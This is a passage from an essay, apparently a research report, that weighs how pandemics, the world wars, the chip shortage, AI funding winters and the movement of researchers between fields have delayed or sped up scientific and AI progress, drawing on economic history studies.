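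Berkes and colleagues suspect that longer closures helped by reducing uncertainty and keeping businesses intact. They say their data don't allow a formal test of this, but some of the details fit. Teams are harder to rebuild than a lone inventor's workshop, and in the cities with long restrictions, patents with several inventors rose by 20 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for patents with one inventor. The largest gains went to teams whose patents belonged to a company or other organisation. Berkes and colleagues also cite the economic historian Howard Bodenhorn, who attributed most of the economic losses to periods of high mortality, when people were missing from work, and only a minor part to the restrictions.

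The comparison with 2020 also has limits. The most common measure in 1918 was closing schools, which probably did little to keep inventors apart, and most individual measures lasted a few weeks. People in cities with short restrictions may also have stayed at home voluntarily, so behaviour in the two groups of cities may have differed less than the official restrictions did.

### Scientists' working time during COVID-19

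COVID-19's effect on research effort was measured directly. In mid-April 2020, Myers, Tham and colleagues sent a survey to 400,000 American and European researchers who had published journal articles, and reported the results in *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020). Within a week they had full answers from 4,535 people who held faculty posts or led research groups. The average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Nearly all of the lost time came from research, which fell by 24 per cent, while teaching time barely changed.

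Chemists and biologists, who need laboratories, lost between 30 and 40 per cent of their research time. Computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and economists reported the smallest declines, and losses differed between fields by as much as a factor of four. Yet differences between fields explained less of the variation than differences between people within them. Whether a scientist's own institution had closed predicted very little. Having a child under five at home was associated with a further loss of 16 per cent, the largest effect of any personal circumstance in the survey. AI researchers could therefore lose a good part of the day to childcare even when their computers were running normally.

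Scientists' working hours mostly recovered within months. In *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in January 2021 using the same sampling method. The working week was only 2.2 hours shorter than before the pandemic, compared with 7.1 hours shorter in April 2020. Scientists also reported publishing only slightly less in 2020 than in 2019.

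Scientists had, however, started far fewer projects. The share who began no new project rose from about 9 per cent in 2019 to 27 per cent in 2020. The roughly one-third of respondents who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change, but the rest started 36 per cent fewer projects, or about one fewer each than the usual three a year. The decline was much the same in every field, including computer science, where working hours had fallen relatively little. Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists may have kept up their output by finishing established work and going back to old data. If so, the decline in new projects would take years to affect publications.

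Across the two groups, scientists started about a quarter fewer projects in 2020. If the missing projects were as good as those that went ahead, a year at that level means losing about three months of new work. People probably dropped their weaker ideas first, which would make the loss smaller. But one project often needs the results of another, so delays can add up. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* reports a survey at a large British institute, where researchers expected a delay of six months to their own advances but of nearly a year and a half to major advances for patients. They made these estimates in the middle of the crisis, when they had reason to be pessimistic. Still, it is plausible that delays add up this way, and a model that treats all research as interchangeable leaves out the effect.

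All these surveys were voluntary, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Publication data don't have this problem. Gao and colleagues examined 9.5 million papers and found that new pairs of co-authors became about 5 per cent less common on papers unrelated to COVID-19. The fall was larger in the second half of 2020, which is what we would expect if fewer people were meeting and starting work together.

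After 2021, collaboration changed in a different direction, with co-authors increasingly coming from different institutions and living further apart. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, a study of 1.6 million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. First-year citations per preprint rose until 2020 and then began to fall, even excluding papers on COVID-19. Venturini and colleagues suspect that remote work reduced the quality of research because people no longer had chance conversations.

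That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The pandemic affected scientists everywhere, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. A paper's early citations also depend on how many other people are writing, what they are writing about and how quickly they cite each other, all of which were changing at the time. The fall in citations suggests that something changed after 2020, but it is weaker evidence of what remote work did.

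### The rush into COVID research

Many of the scientists who kept working switched to COVID-19. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) found in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* that 720,801 people had published on it by August 2021, more than 7 per cent of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. The subject gained about 245,000 new authors in 2020, while research on HIV and AIDS had never gained more than about 18,000 in a year. Authors came from all 174 subfields of science in the study, including architecture and ornithology.

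Science had never before diverted effort on this scale, but the work took up less of researchers' time than the number of authors suggests. Papers on COVID-19 made up only 3.7 per cent of the scientific literature over the period, about half the share of authors who contributed to them. Many people evidently wrote or helped with one paper and spent the rest of their time on their usual work. Letters, notes and editorials accounted for about a fifth of the COVID-19 output. In physics and astronomy, only 1.7 per cent of established authors took part.

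The survey by Gao and colleagues gives a much higher figure, with about a third of scientists doing some research on COVID-19. The two numbers measure different things, since a scientist can work on a subject without having published on it yet. Scientists who had changed their plans may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about the pandemic.

Ioannidis and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the authors they counted did most of their COVID-19 work outside the three subfields in which they had published most. One, an expert on solar cells, wrote about infections among hospital staff. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and co-authors use the term "pivot penalty" for their finding that new work tends to have less impact the further it departs from a researcher's earlier work.

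Diverting researchers therefore takes their hours away from the old field and gives the new field less than the same number of specialists would. Researchers who return to their old field after a year will find it familiar, but those who return after fifteen years might face a pivot penalty there too, since the field will have changed.

Part of the penalty may have other causes. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), written for The Unjournal, praises the data but suggests several alternative explanations. For instance, rewards for unfamiliar work may arrive later, and journals' preferences may have changed over time. The evaluator also thinks the paper pays too little attention to the benefits of changing direction. A scientist whose move produces a poorly cited paper might still bring back a useful method, and in an emergency, a mediocre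 contribution to a vaccine could be worth more than excellent research on fish.

The case that the pandemic stimulated science rests mainly on research into COVID-19 itself. *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty (2020)* treats the speed of vaccine development as a sign that COVID-19 encouraged new ideas. Gao and colleagues' figures partly support this, since new pairs of co-authors became 40 per cent more common on papers about COVID-19. But governments and scientists were all trying to advance that field, while other fields started fewer projects, so the stimulus to vaccine research is no reason to expect one in AI.

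### AI from 2020 to 2022

AI research continued through the COVID-19 pandemic and produced some of its best-known results. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that surprised biologists. Google's PaLM, a still larger language model, followed in April 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

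A list of successes is weak evidence about delays, though. Researchers had done most of the work behind GPT-3 before the first lockdowns, and a project that the pandemic kept people from starting in 2020 would be missing from the list for 2022.

Publication counts are no more decisive. *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual report on the state of AI, gives about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and more than 242,000 for 2023, an average increase of about 9 per cent a year. A weak 2020 followed by a strong 2021 could produce the same total growth.

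The computing power used to train AI models is a better guide, because it grows so fast that even a short pause should be visible in the data. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that it had grown by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024, and that the earlier trend, measured up to 2022, had held. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year since 2020. These figures show no sign of a lasting slowdown beginning with the pandemic.

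COVID-19 could still have caused a short delay. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for growth in the computing power of language models is four- to six-fold a year. Over three years, that compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold, a difference equal to about nine months of growth at the central estimate. If COVID-19 delayed or advanced AI by three months, the effect would be too small to detect in the trend.

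### The chip shortage

The pandemic also led to a shortage of computer chips that lasted from 2020 until 2023. In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled their orders for chips. At the same time, people who had begun working and studying at home bought laptops, monitors and games consoles, so chipmakers gave the spare capacity to those products. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, chipmakers had no capacity left for the carmakers.

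The chip shortage worsened when a winter storm shut factories in Texas in February 2021 and a fire damaged an important plant in Japan the following month. American sanctions had already encouraged Chinese companies to stockpile chips. Chipmakers could not increase supply quickly, because a new factory takes years to build. The shortage eased during 2022, when demand for home electronics fell, but some carmakers were still waiting for parts in 2023.

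The computing power used to train AI models kept growing during the chip shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main reason for this growth since 2018 has probably been that companies used more chips at once, so a shortage could have slowed it. One reason it didn't is that the hardest chips to get were the older, simpler ones that cars mostly use, while AI processors come from the most advanced production lines. Graphics processors, which most AI models run on, were also scarce, but AI laboratories were still small customers. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in May 2020 had 10,000 of them, while the industry sold tens of millions a year. A well-funded laboratory could outbid gamers. It could also train each model for longer on the chips it already had, and longer training runs did contribute to the growth.

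Those conditions may not hold next time. AI companies are now among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so they can no longer draw their supply from a much bigger market. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of AI's computing power.

The industry sold more chips in 2021 than in any previous year, but demand grew faster than production. The staff of the most advanced plants survived and mostly stayed at work. The shortage therefore does not show what happens when a pandemic stops factories from working.

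### Whether COVID-19 sped AI up or slowed it down

Those who think the pandemic sped AI up point to the demand for digital services. The number of people using Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, rose sharply from April 2020, according to Microsoft figures that Venturini and colleagues collected. A year later it had nearly doubled, and it kept rising after the emergency ended. Cloud-computing companies earned more and built more data centres, and low interest rates made it cheaper to invest in technology. Epoch AI reports that most of the growth in computing power used to train AI comes from higher spending, so anything that enriched the companies doing the spending could have helped speed AI up.

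The pandemic boom in demand for computing was only loosely connected to progress in AI. A data centre built for video calls does not necessarily contain chips suitable for training large models. The boom also brought forward some purchases that people would have made later, and by 2022 computer sales were falling and technology companies were cutting costs. The same demand for electronics had helped cause the chip shortage, so it both helped and hindered AI development.

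The lost hours of 2020, the missing projects, the scarcity of graphics processors and the decline in new collaborations, however, suggest that the pandemic slowed progress. Computer scientists lost comparatively few hours, and the large laboratories could pay for chips. The missing projects seem the most serious loss, because computer science was affected as much as other fields. Even so, they suggest a delay of only a few months, and there is a good chance that researchers have since made up some of it.

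COVID-19 probably sped up or delayed AI by less than a year, and the evidence doesn't settle which. A larger delay is possible only if AI would otherwise have grown much faster than in the decade before. A larger speed-up should have produced a visible jump above the old trend, but the estimates since 2020 are at most slightly higher. Computing power is only one part of progress, and better algorithms might have arrived earlier or later without changing the size of the models.

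### What follows for a worse pandemic

None of the three pandemics combined a very high death rate with a modern research system. The Black Death killed a large share of the population in a world without laboratories, power grids or chip factories. COVID-19 struck a world that had all three, but it killed such a small share of working-age people that nearly every scientist was available again within a year. Any estimate of what a plague with a death rate of 10 or 20 per cent would do to AI research has to combine the deaths from one case with the economy from another, and no historical record shows how the two would interact.

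Scientists lost research time in 2020 because laboratories closed, children were at home and people feared infection. Hardly any of the loss came from scientists dying, so it would be a mistake to estimate the effect of a deadlier pandemic simply by scaling up from COVID-19. In the worst weeks, when the disease had killed about 115,000 people worldwide, scientists lost a quarter of their research time. The 1918 influenza killed a far larger share of the population, yet American patenting began to recover while the pandemic was at its height. The early losses depended more on how people responded than on how many died, and a government facing a deadlier disease would have reason to impose stricter closures for longer.

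Corrêa and de Oliveira, who considered COVID-19 alongside the idea of a singularity, concluded that humanity's biggest problem in managing existential risks is its poor ability to coordinate. They were worried about controlling advanced AI safely, but coordination also affects how quickly research recovers. Berkes and colleagues suggested that a coordinated response protected businesses in 1918, which is consistent with this, although they couldn't test the suggestion directly.

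The relatively quick recoveries of 1918 and 2020 also depended on conditions that a worse pandemic could remove. Most researchers survived, their institutions still existed and their machines still worked. Under those conditions, even a sharp fall in effort resembles the temporary losses in the earlier model, which caused delays of months. The Black Death shows that widely shared skills can survive the deaths of a third of the people who hold them. The evidence is less encouraging for systems that need many specialists to maintain them every day, such as Egypt's irrigation network, and a modern chip factory is more like that network than a mason's workshop.

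## Scientists killed, expelled and reassigned in the world wars

A pandemic takes scientists from their work, shuts their laboratories and separates them from their colleagues in the same months, so it is hard to tell which loss does the most damage. In the world wars, these losses occurred more separately. Germany began expelling scientists in 1933 while their laboratories were intact. Ten years later, bombs wrecked laboratories, but most of the scientists who worked in them survived. For several years after 1918, Allied scientists shut out their German colleagues, although both sides still had people and equipment.

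Governments also moved thousands of researchers into military work. Some of that work produced electronic computers, so the diversion helped the technology on which a singularity would depend.

### People and buildings

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the civil service, which included university professors. By 1940 it had driven out about 15 per cent of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities. The losses were very uneven. Göttingen, then perhaps the world's leading centre for mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost nobody. Allied bombing was just as uneven, destroying some institutes and missing others.

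In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used this unevenness to compare the value of people with that of buildings and equipment. He followed science departments at German and Austrian universities and checked whether those with heavier losses published less afterwards than those with lighter ones. The comparison is fairly reliable because neither kind of loss had much to do with how well a department was doing. The government expelled people for their ancestry or politics, and bomber crews did not specifically target physics institutes.

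Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varied) in the short run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05. Bombed departments caught up after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when Waldinger's data end. Losing star scientists did by far the most harm, because departments then found it harder to attract other good people.

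People may not always matter four times as much as equipment. A German mathematician of the 1930s needed a library and a blackboard, and even a physicist's apparatus could often be rebuilt in the department's own workshop. West Germany also rebuilt its universities during an economic boom, when foreign suppliers could sell it whatever it lacked. An AI laboratory depends on chips from a handful of factories, and if those factories were gone, nobody could sell it replacements.

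### Germany's loss and the world's

Waldinger measured the long-lasting effect as a difference between departments, so some of it may not be a loss to science as a whole. Suppose a young physicist chooses Munich over Göttingen because Max Born, who led theoretical physics at Göttingen until 1933, is no longer there. The gap between the two departments grows by twice the physicist's output, although his choice doesn't reduce the total output of physics.

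Many of the expelled scientists continued working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the fields of chemistry where refugees from Germany worked. The refugees' own patents account for only part of the increase, because the refugees also drew Americans into their specialities. Part of what Germany lost was therefore transferred to the United States, which may have gained more from some of these scientists than Germany would have.

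The transfer was far from complete, since some scholars never got out and others spent years in exile without a proper post. Nobody has a reliable total for the world, which would have to include the work that the dead and the unemployed never did. But for a singularity, the world total matters more than any one country's share, provided that someone has the freedom and money to take the refugees in. If a disaster hit every country at once, refugees would have nowhere to go.

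### Two scientific camps

The First World War better shows what happens when scientists keep their posts but lose touch with each other. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split between the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Harvard's librarians stamped every journal issue on the day it arrived, so the delays are known quite precisely. One German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists then organised a boycott of their former enemies, which officially lasted until 1926.

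Papers published after 1914 cited recent research from the enemy camp about 85 per cent less, relative to research from the author's own country. Iaria and colleagues think that most scientists didn't know about the newer work, because they kept citing enemy papers from before the war. Scientists who refused to cite the enemy out of spite should have stopped citing those too. The two camps' research also became less similar. The similarity of paper titles across the camps, measured with software that recognises related terms, fell by about half a standard deviation.

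To see whether the isolation harmed research, they compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best work with fields that had not. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations of leading research went to what became the enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied on the Central Powers more than almost anyone, published 55 per cent fewer than a field that cited leading research only from its own country.

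Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers, ranked by how often later scientists cited them, did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 per cent. In fields like American biochemistry, the estimates imply that the chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination fell to zero. This result is less certain than the others because such papers are very rare and the sample contains only 234 nominees.

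Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other effects of the war on scientists. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists in their sample did not die at an unusual rate during the war. Many chemists had worked on poison gas, including a German team with seven future Nobel laureates, but excluding chemists hardly changed the results. Lost contact remains the most likely explanation.

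By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, yet the scientists who had depended on enemy research were still publishing relatively little in 1930. The temporary loss of access seems to have set these scientists back for a very long time, but the sample includes only people who held a university post by 1914, so it can't show whether younger scientists made up the shortfall. Some did in physics, where Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, who were about twelve when the war began, helped to create quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, while the boycott was still in force. As in the study of American cities during the 1918 influenza, the method also removes any effect common to everyone, so it doesn't measure the world's total loss.

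Another reason the youngest adults are missing from the obituaries is that many died in the trenches while still students. Most of their professors were too old to fight. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which trained many of France's best mathematicians, lost a large part of the students it sent to the front. French mathematicians who studied there in the 1920s later complained that they had learned from old men, because the generation that should have taught them was dead. Several went to Germany to catch up. The deaths set French mathematics back by years, but the subject had continued in other countries, where the French could go to learn it.

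A similar split in AI research would slow both sides even if nobody stopped work. Suppose two equally large blocs had been sharing everything and dividing the work between them, and then cut all contact for good. Each would have to make every later advance by itself. In the earlier model of research effort, each bloc would progress like a world that had permanently lost half its research effort, a loss that delays progress by at most one doubling time (about three and a half years at the growth rate used there). The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies and countries already duplicate much of each other's work and some results always leak. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity reached Britain during the First World War through the neutral Netherlands, and British astronomers tested it during an eclipse in 1919.

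### When a leading scientist dies

The British physicist Henry Moseley was killed at Gallipoli in 1915, aged 27. Two years earlier he had shown how to determine an element's place in the periodic table from its X-rays, and many of his colleagues expected him to win a Nobel Prize. Manne Siegbahn, in neutral Sweden, took up the same line of work and won the prize for 1924. Moseley's death didn't stop progress in his field, though we can't know what else he would have discovered.

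One case proves little, but in *Superstar Extinction*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) looked for the same pattern after the early, unexpected deaths of 112 academic stars. The stars' collaborators then published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. For a star with 40 regular collaborators, that would be like losing another two or three researchers. The losses were concentrated among people working on similar ideas, and being in the same building or social circle mattered much less. Azoulay and colleagues infer that collaborators suffered mainly from losing the star's ideas.

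The effect on a whole field is different. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died prematurely with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The dead scientists' collaborators contributed fewer articles to these fields. People who had never worked with them contributed 8.6 per cent more on average, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these people were new to the field and brought in ideas from elsewhere.

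The title refers to a remark by the physicist Max Planck that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that stars tend to stay in charge of their fields a little too long, and that outsiders are reluctant to challenge them. Even after a star died, outsiders mostly stayed away from fields where the star's allies still controlled funding and opinion.

This is consistent with Waldinger's finding that departments suffered badly from losing their stars, because losing a star can affect a department and its field differently. The department becomes less attractive to the best applicants, who go to other universities. Newcomers may still find the field more attractive than before, because they have more room in it.

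All this makes it less likely that a disaster could stop AI by killing a few leading researchers. Their closest colleagues would produce somewhat less, and one company might fall behind its rivals. But other researchers would have the opportunity and motive to take over the problems the dead had been working on, perhaps with better ideas. A disaster that killed only a few dozen famous people, such as a fire at a conference, would leave nearly all these other researchers alive.

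The studies do not show that such a loss would be harmless. The median age at death in Azoulay and Graff-Zivin's *One superstar funeral at a time* was 61, so many of the life scientists had probably done their best work already, whereas leading AI researchers are often much younger. Biologists also publish their methods, so others can continue a dead scientist's work, but an AI company may keep an important technique secret, and outsiders would then have to rediscover it. Above all, these scientists died one at a time in a working research system. A plague that killed a fifth of all AI researchers would kill many of the possible newcomers along with the stars, so the evidence from single deaths would no longer apply.

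### Radar, medicine and the atomic bomb

The United States lost few established scientists in the Second World War, but a great many of them switched to war research. In June 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, to organise this work. The OSRD signed more than two thousand contracts with universities and companies, and built few laboratories of its own. Scientists usually stayed civilians, but they often moved a long way. Physicists from across the country joined the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they developed radar. The laboratory opened in late 1940 with a few dozen people and had nearly four thousand by 1945.

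The OSRD's medical committee sponsored work on malaria and blood substitutes and helped turn penicillin from an experimental substance into a mass-produced drug. The OSRD also ran the early research on an atomic bomb until the Army took over. Radar and penicillin depended on discoveries that Britain had handed over to the United States because it lacked the factories to exploit them. Contact between the two countries became much closer than in peacetime, whereas in the First World War even allies had cited each other's recent work less.

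In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the patents that came out of contracts with the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and compared places and technologies with more wartime research to those with less. Places with more wartime research continued to patent more in the same technologies until at least the 1970s, and high-technology companies and jobs grew up around them. American invention as a whole also moved towards the subjects that the OSRD had funded.

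Some of the growth in these places may have come at the expense of others, as with the German departments, but that doesn't explain the shift in subject matter as easily. The shift suggests that researchers do not simply return to their old work once an emergency ends. By then they have new skills, new equipment and students trained in the new subject. A diversion can therefore permanently benefit some fields at the expense of others.

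Diversion also interrupted training. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, Bush estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 American students from earning degrees in science and technology. The government made up much of the shortage by paying for veterans to go to college. In the earlier model's terms, this was a temporary loss with an unusually good recovery, which depended on the country being rich and its universities being intact.

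### Computers built for war

The American army brought scientists into computing during the Second World War because it wanted firing tables, not because anyone thought computing would decide the future. These tables tell gunners how to aim a weapon at a given range and in given weather. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out one shell's path. In 1943 the army agreed to pay John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, at the University of Pennsylvania, to build an electronic machine that could do it in about 30 seconds. The machine, ENIAC, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and many engineers doubted that so many could ever work at the same time. It was finished only after the war, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

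Radar helped computing more indirectly. Radar engineers had learned to store a signal briefly by sending it as sound through a tube of mercury, and several early computers used this method for memory. Frederic Williams, who had worked on radar in Britain, built another kind of memory from a cathode-ray tube, and his group in Manchester used it in 1948 to run the first program stored electronically in a computer. Radar detectors also needed very pure silicon and germanium. Research on those materials helped lead to the transistor, which Bell Laboratories invented in 1947 and on which every modern AI chip depends.

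Several of the first people to write about a singularity had done this wartime work. Good broke German codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing. Von Neumann and Ulam worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Von Neumann, who needed faster calculation for the bomb, became an adviser to the ENIAC group and wrote an influential design for ENIAC's successor.

The war held back some computing too. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had nearly finished an electronic machine for solving equations when both left for war work in 1942, and nobody completed it. In Berlin, Konrad Zuse had built a working programmable computer from telephone relays by 1941, but bombs destroyed it in 1943. His colleague Helmut Schreyer had proposed an electronic version, but the German authorities declined to fund it because they expected to win the war before he could finish. The British built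 ten Colossus code-breaking machines and then kept them secret for about thirty years, so few later designers could learn from them.

On balance, the war probably brought electronic computing forward. ENIAC cost nearly half a million dollars, which no university would have spent on a machine that many experts expected to fail. But Atanasoff and Zuse had both started without a military purpose, and businesses and scientists already had many calculations to do, so electronic computers would likely have appeared before long without the war. The gain may have been only a few years, too little to stand out on Kurzweil's smooth curve. It also went mainly to the United States and Britain, which could afford to fund a risky project during the war and whose laboratories survived it. Zuse saved one unfinished machine by moving it from Berlin to the Alps, and it did not enter regular use until 1950,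 in Switzerland.

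## Researchers leaving AI for other fields

War and disease remove researchers whether or not they want to go. Researchers may also leave AI because another field pays better or looks more interesting, which Chalmers would call disinclination. The argument that this would postpone a singularity has three premises:

1. Progress in AI depends on able researchers.
2. Another field can draw many of them away.
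3. The researchers who stay, together with any newcomers, will not make up the loss.

If all three hold, the singularity comes later than it otherwise would. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the field that gains the researchers gives AI nothing of similar value in return. For example, the engineers who designed graphics processors for video games weren't doing AI research, but the current AI boom began on their chips.

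One way to test whether losing researchers would slow AI is to look at the field's history. AI has already had two "winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm are said to have collapsed.

### The winter of the 1970s

The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980. AI was vulnerable because so much of its money came from ARPA, the American defence research agency. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and ARPA required neither competitive review nor specific results. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. The agency, renamed DARPA, attached more conditions to its grants,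 and by 1974 AI projects found it hard to get money.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, for an independent opinion of AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he claimed only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and conversation. He approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but saw little value in trying to unite the two in a general science of intelligent machines.

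Lighthill's opinion was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him beforehand, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes the steering as quite strong. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country.

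After Lighthill's report, AI research continued at only a few British universities until 1983, when the government, fearing Japanese competition, began funding it again. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to sideline Michie. But in a review that same year, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that AI there was not flourishing as much as he claimed.

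Funding did fall, at least in Britain and at the leading American laboratories, but the number of people interested in AI rose. Haigh found that SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, the ACM, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. That is about 23 per cent a year during the supposed worst years of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

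Joining a society takes much less commitment than a research career, so these figures don't measure how much research the members did. But they are hard to reconcile with an exodus. Haigh points out that the staff and graduates of the laboratories that lost most also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why the 1970s have such a bad reputation.

### The expert-systems crash

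The second winter was more serious. In the early 1980s companies became enthusiastic about expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI. Governments also funded AI through Japan's Fifth Generation project, Britain's £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years.

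In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh explains that most companies never developed the skills to use expert systems well. The systems needed staff to keep their rules up to date, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this for its own. The boom had also driven up the wages of AI specialists, so few companies could afford to copy DEC. Cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with the specialised computers that ran many AI programs, and the market for those specialised computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. At the end of that year DARPA gave up its flagship attempt at a self-driving military vehicle, and later redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical work.

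There are no good figures for how many researchers left AI. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. But Haigh, in *Between the Booms* (2024), reports no evidence that established AI professors moved to other areas in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. The downturn therefore probably kept more people from entering AI than it drove out, and a count of departures would miss those who never entered.

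The loss was smaller than even the conference figures suggest, because much of the work continued under other names. Companies kept writing rule-based programs but called them business logic. Neural network researchers, who already felt unwelcome in mainstream AI, described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Their conference, now called NeurIPS, began in 1987, just as the winter set in, and eventually outgrew the main American AI conference. The winter also didn't reach every country. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

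### Whether the winters delayed modern AI

Modern AI descends mainly from neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential demonstration of back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Most AI researchers accepted the approach only after 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet. Did the second AI winter cause any of this 26-year delay?

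One view is that researchers leaving the field does not delay AI, because neural networks needed computers and data that nobody had. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and its training took five or six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. On paper, those two cards were more than twenty times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of 1993. At the same efficiency, the supercomputer would have needed over four months for one training run, and it was needed for other work. The photographs came from the web, which hardly existed in 1993. Bell Laboratories did get neural networks to read handwritten digits well enough for machines that process cheques, but that was a simpler task because there are only ten digits. If this view is right, researchers who left neural networks in 1990 would otherwise have waited about twenty years for adequate hardware.

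Researchers could have stopped waiting for cheaper hardware sooner. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, a laboratory willing to spend thirty times as much on hardware could have matched AlexNet's two cards about seven years earlier. That would have cost about $30,000 in 2005, when the web already had plenty of photographs to train on. Good methods also seem to have gone unused. Haigh quotes the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2009 summer project at Microsoft, in which Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a speech-recognition system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. A field with more people and money would probably have tried this earlier.

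A longer boom, though, would probably not have paid for neural networks. Funding in the 1980s went overwhelmingly to systems based on hand-written rules, and the leading textbooks either ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a couple of sentences. Haigh argues that loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones, much as outsiders moved into scientific fields after their stars died. If expert systems had stayed profitable for another ten years, Hinton might have had even more trouble finding students.

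The second winter may have delayed modern AI by a few years. A delay of much more than seven years is hard to believe, because the photographs needed for training weren't available before then. The first winter probably mattered less. Computers were so slow at the time that even a thriving field couldn't have trained a useful network, although more people might have found back-propagation sooner.

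The AI winters therefore only modestly support the argument about departing researchers. Other people carried on the work, and they were often not the people the previous generation of AI researchers would have chosen.

### Apollo, finance and advertising

In both AI winters, funding fell before researchers left the field. In other cases, a well-funded new employer has attracted people directly. The largest peacetime example is the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, most of them at private contractors.

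Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that wages rose significantly when the government spent more on research, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Training new people takes years, so at first much of the extra money goes to higher pay for the same people. Firms outside the government programme must then also pay more, so they do less research. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of the benefits of such spending might be 30 to 50 per cent too high because they overlook the rise in wages. His data begin around the time of the Moon landings, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for Apollo itself.

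A sudden national project could therefore make AI researchers scarcer and more expensive to hire. However, Apollo does not seem to have harmed AI much. AI was a tiny field, ARPA funded it generously, and the space programme also helped it. For a time in the early 1960s, the Apollo guidance computer used more than half of all the integrated circuits made in the United States, which gave the young chip industry its first big customer.

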